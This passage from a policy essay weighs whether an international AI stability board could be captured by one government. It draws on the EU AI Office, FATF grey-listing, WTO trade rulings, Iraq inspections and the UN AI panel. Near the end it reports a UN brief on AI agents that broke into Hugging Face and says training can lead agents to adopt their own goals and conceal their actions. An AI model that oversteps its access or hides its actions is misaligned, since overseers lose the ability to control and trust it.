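**China.** The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces interim rules from 2023 on generative AI services offered to the public. It can penalise services that break the rules, order them suspended in serious cases, and have non-compliant foreign services blocked. Since Heron is not on sale in China, the agency would have little to block. Chinese financial regulators could tell banks to prepare for attacks.

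If Heron were Chinese, the agency could question its developer and order changes, and the Americans would be reading about the model from outside. In either case, Chinese experts could examine the board's method and say publicly what they thought of it, but they could not inspect an American Heron without its developer's help.

In a country with no AI regulator, the central bank could warn commercial banks and perhaps order them to update their software. The police could prosecute any hacker they caught under ordinary criminal law. But no official could make the developer answer questions or open Heron to inspection. The government could ask the developer to cooperate or threaten to stop buying its products, but neither would put much pressure on a large company. Mia Mottley's proposal to make a kill switch a condition of sale would help such a country, provided that developers still wanted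 to sell there.

None of the four governments would have to accept the board's finding. But if the Commission withdrew Heron in Europe, a criminal in another country could still use it to attack a bank in Madrid. Only the developer or the American government could stop Heron everywhere. The reply is right that a board would leave enforcement authority where it is, but when a danger crosses borders, the most effective enforcer would be the American government, which critics also expect to dominate the board.

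The imbalance also matters if the AI Office rejects the finding. Suppose the Office investigated, decided that the finding was wrong and left Heron on sale. Europeans would still lose the model if the American government acted on the finding.

### Staff, national authorities and the fight over centralisation

The AI Office has few staff for the authority it holds. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* count of about 40 people in the AI safety unit two months later. If Mills is right about how many companies were in the first round of requests, the unit has little more than one person per company. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the November letter, has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose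 models by 2030, according to Christoph.

Outside experts can fill some of the gap, and the Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent they must be. But Christoph thinks people qualified to assess frontier models are even scarcer than the Office's own staff.

As a result, the Office depends on what developers tell it. The November letter criticised the most demanding duties for resting on companies' own declarations, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check these, including declarations of how much computing power a developer has used. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, has also said enforcement of the Act is "not on the level" he would like.

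Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the national authorities that enforce the rules for AI systems, including one as a single point of contact. By March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27, according to Marcelin, though more may have followed since. The gaps matter if another company has built Heron into a product, because a citizen harmed by that product might have had no obvious authority to complain to. They don't affect the Office's powers over Heron itself.

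The Commission responded by proposing, in its original version of the Digital Omnibus, that the AI Office also supervise AI systems whose provider had built the underlying model, along with those that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. Italy, Germany and several other countries objected that this would undermine their own regulators, according to MLex's *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback*. Their complaint resembles the fear of a central body with too much power, even though these governments share a parliament and a court with the Commission and can vote down its proposals. Governments with none of those ties would presumably guard their authority over AI even more closely, so they would be unlikely to let an international board gain enforcement powers gradually.

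### American pressure on European enforcement

A regulator with the law and the evidence on its side may still hesitate to act if it expects another government to retaliate. Events in 2025 gave European officials good reason to expect retaliation. In April the American mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. In August Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. When Howard Lutnick visited Brussels in November, he linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.

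The sharpest clash came after the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act on 5 December 2025. Eleven days later the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets, including Mistral. On 23 December the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw the drafting of the Act. The others ran organisations that campaign against online hate or disinformation.

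These threats mostly concerned social media, competition and taxes. But an order to withdraw a leading American model would cost its developer far more than €120 million, so Washington would probably react at least as strongly. Visa bans could also hamper AI enforcement, because an evaluator who cannot enter the United States cannot work alongside a developer's engineers in San Francisco. The AI Office is considering this kind of on-site work. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to an AI Office workshop on "embedded evaluations".

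So far the pressure has not stopped the Commission from acting. It fined X despite the earlier threats, and it sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the visa bans. In the autumn of 2026, Virkkunen acknowledged American opposition to international regulation and said the EU would keep enforcing its rules. Whether the pressure has made the Commission less ambitious is harder to judge. The *New York Times* reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to tighten AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical damage if other countries didn't follow. European companies had also lobbied for delays, so some of this caution might exist without any threat from Washington.

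American law could also conflict with European law. The June order against Anthropic's models covered every foreign national, which would have included the AI Office's evaluators. The Office has only been able to demand access to models since August. If it demanded access while a similar order was in force, the developer would have to break American law or risk a European fine. Most American companies would probably obey their own government, and the Commission would then have to decide whether to fine them for it.

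A board might make this kind of pressure easier or harder to apply. If it found Heron dangerous, the Commission could present a withdrawal as a response to an international finding, and American officials would struggle to call it protectionism. But if the board had cleared Heron, perhaps because the United States had withheld unfavorable results, a European recall would look like an attack on a successful American company, and Washington could cite the board's report when announcing the tariffs.

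### Can a regulator reject a finding that it cannot test?

The EU AI Office can legally act alone, but it needs a convincing reason, and the best one is a new test with a different result. The Office has a legal right to the access needed for such a test and can hire some people who know how to attack a simulated bank, while most governments have neither the right nor the people.

A regulator can sometimes find a mistake without repeating the test. If the board's testers had given Heron a working staff password at the start, the claim that the model broke in "unaided" would be wrong, and a competent bank supervisor could spot this by reading a description of the method. But the board would have to describe its method in some detail, and it would have a good reason not to do so for a finding about hacking.

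Officials also have more to fear from rejecting a true warning than from accepting a false one. If a regulator accepts a false warning about Heron, the developer loses sales and most people never hear about it. But if it rejects a true one and a bank loses its customers' savings a month later, everyone will know that the regulator had been warned. An official with no test results would need unusual courage to reject a warning. Premise (c) therefore holds better for a regulator with its own laboratory than for one with only the legal right to disagree.

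False reassurance is a harder problem, and the IMF's history suggests that a dominant government would more often seek leniency for its friends than condemnation of its rivals. If the board wrongly cleared Heron, a regulator would have no warning to reject and would have to suspect a problem by itself. The AI Office can open an investigation without an alert, but with about 40 people it must choose its cases, and a clean report from a respected board would be a sensible reason to investigate a different model instead. In a country with no AI regulator, nobody would check the board's finding.

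Regulators can share some of this work. According to Christoph, the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea belong to an international network that develops common approaches to evaluating advanced AI. Common methods would help the AI Office interpret British or Japanese test results and compare them with the board's. Common methods would help less if every member relied on the same American company for access.

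The November letter to EU leaders asked for stronger verification in Europe and for EU support for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada had proposed. The verification was meant to let the EU check what developers tell it, but the two requests fit together because engineers who can check a developer's claim that Heron is safe could also check the same claim from the board.

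## Findings: how they change behaviour without legal force

A regulator that rejects a finding decides only what its own government will do, so investors, customers and other governments can still act on it. Premise 3 of the objection is that they will, while premise (a) of the reply is that power over others requires enforcement authority. The record of older international bodies, on subjects from money laundering to tinned fish, provides evidence about both premises. A country that ignores a finding or standard without legal force can still suffer for it, because investors leave, because another area of law gives the finding or standard weight, or because other countries stop buying from it.

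### Investors and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It publishes a "grey list" of countries that have serious weaknesses in their controls and have promised to fix them. FATF calls on governments to take countermeasures against the few countries on its separate blacklist, such as North Korea. It does not ask for penalties against countries on the grey list.

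The IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated how much foreign money a country loses when FATF puts it on its grey list. This is hard to measure because the problems that put a country on the list can also drive investors away. Investors might avoid a country with badly run banks even if FATF had never listed it.

They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 countries, mostly emerging or developing, 28 of which FATF had listed. They left out China, partly because of its size. They then assembled 2,842 variables that might explain the flows, such as credit ratings, exchange rates and American interest rates, along with combinations of these. An ordinary regression can't handle so many, so they used lasso, a technique that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find the variables that best predicted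 inflows, and again to find those that best predicted a listing. Finally, they ran an ordinary regression with both sets, comparing inflows around the time of a listing with inflows at other times while holding those variables constant.

Inflows were lower by 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP in the period from three quarters before a listing to three quarters after it (95 per cent confidence interval about 4.6 to 10.5 per cent). A country that produces $10 billion of goods and services in a quarter would therefore receive about $760 million less. When Kida and Paetzold looked only one quarter either side of the listing, the estimate fell to 4.8 per cent. Their simpler comparison of inflows over time also showed a rapid recovery after the first drop.

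The estimate rests on few cases, since listings made up only about 0.7 per cent of the observations. Earlier research was mixed. Kudrle found little systematic effect in 38 tax havens, while Collin, Cook and Soramaki found that the rest of the world sent 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments to listed countries.

A newer study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), found a smaller effect when it tried to separate the impact of the formal listing from what investors had already learned during FATF's long evaluations. It estimated that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million for the country in the example. Countries that FATF removed from the list regained only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

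Even by the smaller estimate, the list imposes a substantial cost without ordering anyone to do anything, so premise (a) looks false if power means the ability to change what others do. But regulators drive part of the market's reaction. A bank in Frankfurt that deals with a listed country must carry out extra checks, because the EU largely copies the grey list into its own list of high-risk countries. The bank's supervisor may also ask why it accepted the risk. An AI stability board would at first have no such network of supervisors, so its findings might cost a country less than a grey-listing does.

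Step 4 of the objection can fail if a government slants a board's findings so openly that nobody trusts them. But the Frankfurt bank would probably follow FATF's list even if it suspected that politics had influenced it, because the bank needs to avoid trouble with its supervisor.

Politics has influenced FATF's grey list at least once. In February 2018 the United States, with British, French and German support, pushed FATF to add Pakistan. China and Saudi Arabia resisted at first, then gave way. Pakistan joined the list that June and left it in October 2022, after passing a series of new laws on terrorist financing and money laundering. Pakistan's controls were in fact weak, and the new laws may have done some good. But other countries had weak controls too, and a government that can influence which of them are listed can use the list for its own ends without falsifying any findings.

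### How trade law gave weight to a sardine standard

In 1989 the European Communities (EC), the EU's forerunner, ruled that only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, could be sold in tins as sardines. This species lives mainly around the coasts of Europe and North Africa. Peru, which cans a related Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*, couldn't sell it in Europe as "sardines".

An international standard supported Peru's position. In 1978 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body that writes food standards, had adopted a voluntary standard for tinned sardines. It allowed the Pacific species to be sold as "sardines" if the name also included a country, region or species, as in "Pacific sardines".

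Governments became less free to reject Codex's voluntary standards in 1995, when the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade came into force. Article 2.4 requires members to base their technical rules on relevant international standards unless these would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

In 2001 Peru challenged the EC's rule on sardine labels at the WTO, in *EC–Sardines*. The EC argued that European consumers understood "sardines" to mean the European species and that other labels would mislead them. In September 2002 the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, sided with Peru. It ruled that Peru had to show that the Codex standard was suitable, and found that Peru had done so. It also held that a standard can count as an international standard even if the body behind it did not adopt it by consensus. In 2003 the EC changed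 its rule to allow other species to be labelled "sardines" together with their scientific name.

The same could happen with an AI board's standards, though not with a finding about a particular model. Suppose a board publishes a method for testing AI in medical scanners, and India requires a different test. A country that exports scanners could challenge India's test, and India might have to defend it before a trade panel. This weakens premise (c) of the reply, that regulators can reject what the board publishes. A government that had shaped the board's method would gain influence over Indian law without having any power over Indian officials.

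The agreement is limited to goods, so it would apply to scanners, cars and robots. A chatbot that customers use over the internet is more likely to count as a service, and the trade rules on services give international standards less weight.

The agreement also covers only standards from bodies that are open to all WTO members. When Mexico challenged American labels for "dolphin-safe" tuna, it relied on a standard from a regional dolphin agreement. The Appellate Body held in 2012 that this standard did not count as international, because new countries could join the dolphin agreement only by invitation. A forum of invited democracies would probably have the same problem. A board that China and Kenya could join would be harder for the United States to control, but its standards would carry more weight in trade law.

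The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new judges. A government that loses before a panel can now leave the case unresolved by appealing, unless it has agreed to another form of arbitration. Peru might find it harder to win today against an opponent that wanted to delay.

### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes basing trade barriers on findings. An International AI Organization would check whether each country's oversight of AI met minimum standards, and would certify countries rather than companies or models. Member states would pass laws banning imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop selling chips to those countries.

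The organisation would punish nobody, so premise (b) would hold. The penalties would come from national law, and in the strongest version a country would have to adopt them to keep its own certificate. Trager and colleagues note that international enforcement is usually difficult because governments must act together to impose a penalty, whereas here they would have to act together to avoid imposing one.

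Suppose the organisation refused to certify Vietnam because its regulator had too few inspectors. A Vietnamese factory that used a Vietnamese model to design chairs could no longer sell them in Japan, and a Japanese minister who thought the decision unfair would have to enforce the ban or risk Japan's own certificate. The factory could sell there again by switching to a model from a certified country, perhaps an American one. A government with influence over certification would therefore have a commercial reason to be strict with other countries' regulators.

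Trager and colleagues saw the danger of political misuse. They wanted a governing board that included technical experts, civil society, and representatives of states with and without frontier developers. They also thought it might be necessary to begin with a small group of countries, which would get the first chance to write the standards.

Aviation offers a partial precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization, one of the bodies the proposal is modelled on, writes safety standards, and the US aviation regulator judges for itself whether other countries' authorities meet them. In May 2021 the regulator decided that Mexico's did not, and Mexican airlines could not add services to the United States until it restored Mexico's rating in September 2023. Access to the American market gave the standard its force. Conditional access to frontier models would give the board's findings force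 in a similar way.

### Findings that strong states ignored

In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm, and weapons inspectors returned after four years away. Hans Blix led the search for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles. Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the International Atomic Energy Agency, led the search for a nuclear programme. They could inspect sites and report to the Council, but they had no say in what governments did next.

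On 27 January 2003 Blix reported that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, quoted this nine days later in presenting the American case to the Council. The reports of 7 March gave that case less support. ElBaradei said his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and that documents supposedly showing a uranium deal with Niger were not authentic. Blix said that Iraq was cooperating more and that the remaining work would take months. The American-led invasion began on 20 March, and the search that followed found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

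The US government quoted the finding that supported its case for war and invaded despite the ones that did not. Iraq, however, had to admit the inspectors and destroy missiles that Blix judged too long-range, because refusing would have strengthened that case.

Bank rules are a less dramatic example. In December 2017 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision agreed the last part of Basel III, the capital standards it drew up after the 2008 financial crisis. This part limits how far banks can use their own estimates of risk to reduce the capital they must hold. American regulators helped to write it. The committee's members were to apply it from January 2022 but later postponed it by a year because of the pandemic.

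American regulators did not publish a draft rule until July 2023. It would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by about 16 per cent, and the banks fought it with lobbying and television advertisements. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined a version with an increase of about 9 per cent. At the start of 2026, three years after the postponed deadline, the United States still had no final rule.

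By delaying the standard at home, the United States also weakened it in other countries. Britain moved its start date to January 2027, and the EU applied most of the rules in January 2025 but postponed the part on trading risks. Both were worried about how their banks would compete with American ones.

Powers other than the dominant government can also disregard a finding. In December 2014 the Basel Committee published a review that rated the EU "materially non-compliant" with its capital standards, partly because of lenient treatment of loans to small businesses. The EU kept that treatment and later extended it.

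These cases don't refute premise 3, because the objection requires other states to respond to a board's output, and the dominant government can remain free to disregard it. But Basel III suggests a limit to what a government can gain this way. If American developers ignored a board's testing standard, European developers would demand the same freedom, and the United States would lose some of the influence it had gained by writing the standard.

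### Who can afford to ignore a finding

Banks can stop dealing with Barbados much more easily than with New York, so a critical FATF finding puts less pressure on the United States. In 2016 FATF's assessors gave the country their lowest rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, a basic protection against money laundering. FATF did not put the United States on its grey list, and foreign investors did not leave. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, so the finding may have had some effect. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted all domestic companies from the requirement.

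None of the 19 countries on the grey list in February 2021 belonged to the G20. This partly reflects real differences in supervision, which is usually better funded in rich countries. Turkey and South Africa, both G20 members, have since spent time on the list, so large economies are not always exempt. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, particularly those most open to trade and foreign capital. One exception is the United Arab Emirates, which was on the list from March 2022 to February 2024 while Dubai's property market boomed.

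The same difference could be large in AI. If a board reported that a Kenyan company's model gave dangerous medical advice, a German hospital would switch to another model, and the company might not survive. If the board reported the same about the best American model, the hospital might find that every replacement made more mistakes, so it would probably add some safeguards and keep using the model. Neither finding would be legally binding, but only the first would do the company much damage.

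This weakens the reply for most of the world. Under premise (c), all governments are free to reject a finding, but a government can do so without much harm only if others depend too heavily on its companies to avoid them. A slanted board would therefore be more useful for hurting small competitors than for restraining large ones. The United States would gain little by steering a board against China's leading developers, whose customers could mostly ignore the board's findings, but an unfavourable report could ruin a start-up in Nairobi before anyone had checked it.

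### What a finding can cost a dominant government

Sometimes a finding protects the weaker side. Peru could not have forced open the European market alone, but it succeeded with the help of a voluntary standard and a tribunal. This worked only because neither side controlled the standard and Europe was willing to obey the ruling.

The Iraq inspections also had some effect on the United States, even though they did not prevent the war. The United States, Britain and Spain wanted a second Security Council resolution to authorise force, which required nine of 15 votes and no veto. Undecided members such as Mexico and Chile could point to Blix's request for more time, and on 17 March the three governments withdrew their draft for lack of support. Canada announced the same day that it would not join an invasion without the Council's approval. France and Russia, which had their own interests in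 Iraq, had also threatened vetoes, so the inspectors' reports were not the only reason the draft lacked support. But the United States went to war with fewer allies and without the legal authorisation it had sought.

ElBaradei also kept his job. The Bush administration opposed a third term for him but found little support and dropped its opposition in June 2005. American opposition therefore doesn't always succeed, although José Bustani, the head of the chemical weapons body, had lost his post three years earlier after a similar campaign.

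An AI board might have been useful in this way in June 2026, after the US order against Anthropic's models. Anthropic had concluded that weaker models could find the same software flaws, but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. A board could have checked it by running one of those models, China's Kimi K2.7. If the board had confirmed Anthropic's result, European governments could have quoted its finding when they asked Washington to restore access. The board would first have needed details of the flaws, which the American government or the companies could have refused to share.

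This is the best argument against premise 5 of the objection, which denies that a board could reduce a dominant government's influence. It depends on the board's willingness to publish something its strongest member dislikes, so it can't answer the objection if that member already decides what the board publishes. Even then, a government that had praised the board's earlier reports would find it awkward to dismiss the next one.

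### The FSB's work on AI in 2026

The FSB's experience with frontier models in 2026 is a current example of how a body without legal force works. It began with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability that only selected organisations could use. FSB representatives discussed the model in April, amid concern that financial systems outside the United States were disadvantaged by their limited access to it, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos*.

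The FSB decided to collect what its members knew about the risks and pass it on to regulators and central bankers. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, who heads the FSB's committee on vulnerabilities, said the purpose was "so that everybody is working with the right information". He added that there was no immediate crisis, but that AI was changing the threat. In May Anthropic was due to brief FSB finance ministries and central banks at the request of the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (2026).

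This helped a bank supervisor in Brazil or Indonesia, which without the FSB would have had to ask American officials or Anthropic separately, with little to offer in return. But the FSB could share only what its members and Anthropic chose to reveal.

On 31 August Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He called cyberattacks the "most immediate concern" from frontier AI and warned that many jurisdictions lacked protocols for managing the development and release of the most advanced models (Cooban, *Advanced AI threatens the world's financial system, watchdog says*, 2026). He wrote that the safe release of models "on a global basis" should "in my view" be a priority (Euronews, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*, 2026). The words "in my view" are significant because the FSB's members adopt its recommendations by consensus,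 whereas its chair can express a view in a letter without asking each of them to agree.

The letter was more specific about banks than about AI developers. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), financial firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines, after a serious attack. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reported that Bailey also wanted them to prepare for attacks that disrupted several firms or a shared technology supplier at once, and that the FSB was examining how they could safely use frontier models for defence. Bailey left action on the release of models to national authorities. The FSB, whose expertise is in finance, would consider what it could do "within its mandate and expertise" (FSB, 2026).

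The immediate response was mild. The G20 ministers, meeting in North Carolina that day and the next, backed investment in AI and called for responsible innovation and financial stability, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026). Basar's *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (2026) reports that in October the FSB sent the G20 its final sound practices for financial firms adopting AI and said that safe adoption would stay on its agenda in 2027. The United States, which held the G20 presidency, had asked the FSB to work on AI. The practices could help banks withstand attacks, but the FSB had not designed them specifically for the risks of frontier models, according to RegTech Analyst.

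On 16 October Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 planned exercises for officials to rehearse their response to AI risks in finance, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The G7 had not set a date. It had already rehearsed its response to a large cyberattack in May, so Bailey's letter may not have influenced the plan. By mid-October, about seven weeks after the letter, no government appeared to have changed its rules on releasing frontier models because of it, though that is little time to do so.

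One likely reason is that nobody stood to lose anything from the warning. FATF names the countries that fall short, so a bank in Frankfurt knows which customers to check. When the FSB announced Bailey's letter, it named no country that lacked protocols for frontier models. A published list would put more pressure on those governments, but the FSB's members would have to approve it by consensus. The United States, whose framework for testing models before release is officially voluntary, might be on the list and could block it.

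## Rules that would limit one government's hold on a board

The founders of an AI stability board could write rules against each channel of influence that governments have used in older bodies. The table lists eight such rules. A board would need several of them, because a government that loses one channel can often switch to another.

| Rule | Influence it reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
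| Cap on members per country | Filling the board with one country's people | Members from allied countries, or from the country's companies |
| Experts serve in a personal capacity | Instructions from a government | Pressure through an expert's job, grants or visa |
| Rotating chair | Long control of the agenda | The permanent staff who draft the papers |
| Funding by fixed formula | Paying extra for welcome work | Refusing to pay at all |
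| Published dissents | Pressure that a consensus text would hide | Reports that nobody dares to draft |
| Tests repeated in several countries | Mistakes or slant in one country's tests | A home government that refuses everyone access |
| Right to see raw evidence | Releasing only the convenient results | Not running a test, or leaving the board |
| Fixed terms for officials | Removing a director who causes trouble | The choice of a successor |

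### How the rules would work

With a cap of two members per country, the United States could hold at most 5 per cent of the seats on a board of 40. The cap matters most if the board takes votes, since extra seats add little influence under a consensus rule.

A founding text can easily require experts to serve in a personal capacity, but it is hard to check whether they do. An American professor may depend on federal research grants and a Chinese professor on a state university, and both can guess, without being told, what their governments would like.

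A rotating chair stops one government from setting the agenda for a decade. But if the chair changed every year, new chairs would rely on the permanent staff to tell them what needed attention, and influence would shift to whoever recruited those staff. A three-year term, like the FSB's, gives a chair time to learn the job.

Under a funding formula, each member pays a share fixed in advance, usually based on the size of its economy. The member with the largest economy still owes the most and can refuse to pay. The United States paid 22 per cent of the chemical weapons body's budget in 2002. If it owed the same share of an AI board's $40 million budget, a refusal to pay would cost the board $8.8 million. Capping every member's share at 10 per cent would reduce the loss to $4 million, but the other members would have to pay about 15 per cent more every year.

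A UN member loses its vote in the General Assembly once it owes two years' contributions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Losing the vote is a weak threat against a government already thinking of leaving.

Published dissents let readers see where members disagreed. Suppose 18 of a board's 20 members want to report that a model could help someone make a weapon, and the other two object. Under a strict consensus rule, those two could keep the finding out of the report. If the board publishes dissents, the finding stays in, with the two objections printed below it. The developer would certainly quote the objections, and an expert from a country that punishes critics might be afraid to write a dissent.

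Repeating tests in several countries guards against honest mistakes as well as slanted results. If three institutes each had a one in five chance of missing a dangerous capability, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss it 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all used the same American test method, they would tend to make the same mistakes, so the extra tests would add much less. Few countries could run such tests, however. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

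A right to see raw evidence would help members who can't run their own tests. Suppose an American institute reports that a model failed to break into a simulated bank in 50 attempts. The full record might show that the testers stopped each attempt after ten minutes, or left the model's safeguards on. A Kenyan official could notice this without having the computing power to rerun the test. But members still wouldn't learn about tests that the institute never disclosed. To prevent such omissions, the board could require members to register each test before running it, as leading medical journals have required of drug trials since 2005.

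Fixed terms need support from other rules. José Bustani, who headed the chemical weapons body, was dismissed before his fixed term ended, and he won his case only after his successor had taken over. A board could allow dismissal only for stated kinds of misconduct, and only after a tribunal had ruled. It could also bar officials from a second term, since a director who hopes for one has a reason to please whoever might block it.

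### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, a regular review of research on general-purpose AI, has few of these protections. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) noted that Britain had set the procedures by itself and given the chair full editorial control. Bengio has chaired every edition and Britain has provided the secretariat, so the report depends heavily on one government, though critics of an AI board usually have a different government in mind.

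Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The advisers comment on drafts but do not approve them. Under the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, the secretariat recruits the writers, the chair has the final say on whom to recruit, and both try to settle disputes by consensus. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition and had full discretion over its content.

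Recording dissent worked well in the interim report of May 2024. Ireland's adviser thought the report's tone was "excessively negative". The report included a brief note of this objection and was still published, so readers could see that at least one government's nominee disagreed.

The United States backed the first full report in January 2025 but declined to back the second, which came out in February 2026. China nominated an adviser for that edition. The experts concluded that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially, and that methods of managing them were improving but still insufficient.

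The report lost some political weight when it lost American support, but probably little evidence, because its writers rely on published research. That reliance also limits what they can find out. According to Pouget and colleagues, the early process had no way to use classified results or companies' private data. An AI stability board that wanted to test models before release would lose far more if the United States withdrew.

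### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has more of the eight rules in its founding text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and must disclose conflicts of interest. The General Assembly adopted the text in August 2025 without a vote.

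The United States demanded a vote in February 2026, when the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel on AI. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining countries did not vote. China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She also complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, and refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Inquirer reported. António Guterres said the members came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies.

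Two Americans nevertheless serve on the panel, as do two Chinese and two Germans. Because members represent only themselves, the American government's vote did not deprive the panel of American expertise. If the seats had belonged to governments, the American government could have left its own empty.

The cap on members of one nationality doesn't limit how many members work for that country's companies. Oweke reports in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Both of the panel's Americans are university professors, so all four company employees must be nationals of other countries. The rule on affiliation limits each company to two members, but several American companies can have one or two each. This helps the companies more than the American government, although the government has authority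 over them.

Ukraine abstained in protest against the Russian member. Its delegate said this expert had close links to Russian state institutions and helped run a state-owned bank. All members have promised not to accept instructions from any government, but Ukraine evidently doubted that a promise was enough.

The panel is funded from existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. Its July report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the panel had not published the amounts given, any conditions attached, or its members' individual interests, though they stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They wanted donors to pay into a common pool so that no government's money would be tied to a particular piece of work. Rebecca Finlay and Paula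 Bogantes Zamora, who led the safety discussions at the UN's July dialogue on AI, want a trust fund like the IPCC's to pay for poorer participants to attend such talks (Finlay, 2026, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*).

No government approves the panel's text. The July report represents "a broad consensus" of the members, and no member has to agree with every point. Tucker and colleagues think this smooths over disagreements that the panel should have set out. The founding text contains no procedure for handling disagreements, so the panel has to write its own. Britain urged the members to do this and publish the procedure.

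By late November 2026 the panel had published its July report and at least two shorter briefs. The 21 September brief covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The panel found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026)). Experts from 37 countries thus criticised practices at a leading American company without needing anyone's approval.

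Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel was too gentle, treating the break-in mainly as a technical problem with the model when the company's testing and oversight were at fault. They also questioned why the panel chose this incident for its first brief. The panel had not explained how it selects topics, which makes it hard to rule out influence over the agenda. In November it followed with a brief on building AI capacity, a subject China had asked it in February to make a core issue. Many developing countries also care about the subject, so the choice is weak evidence of Chinese influence.

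### The network of testing institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government institutes that test AI. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with nine countries and the EU as members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. China is not a member. The American institute was the first chair, and Britain took over coordination in December 2025, when the network adopted its present name. It seems to have no treaty or common budget, and each institute pays for its own work.

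The network comes closest to meeting the rule on repeated tests. In a 2024 pilot exercise, its members tested Llama 3.1, a model from the American company Meta. They needed no special access because its weights are openly available. In 2025, nine members ran a joint exercise on AI agents without the American institute.

Such exercises are mainly about how to test models. Institutes need to agree on a method because two of them can get different results simply by allowing a model different numbers of attempts, and a board could mistake the difference for political bias. The network does not appear to have published anything in 2026 comparable to the two other bodies' assessments of AI risk, so it offers little evidence about how governments would react to an unwelcome finding.

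### Independence and the risk of losing the evidence

A government that cannot steer a board has less reason to share anything with it. Independent experts write both the UN panel's reports and the Safety Report. The United States opposed the panel's membership and declined to back the latest Safety Report. It has stayed in the network of institutes, where its officials take part and no outside expert judges its companies. If this is a general pattern, a board that adopted all eight rules might never get access to an unreleased American model.

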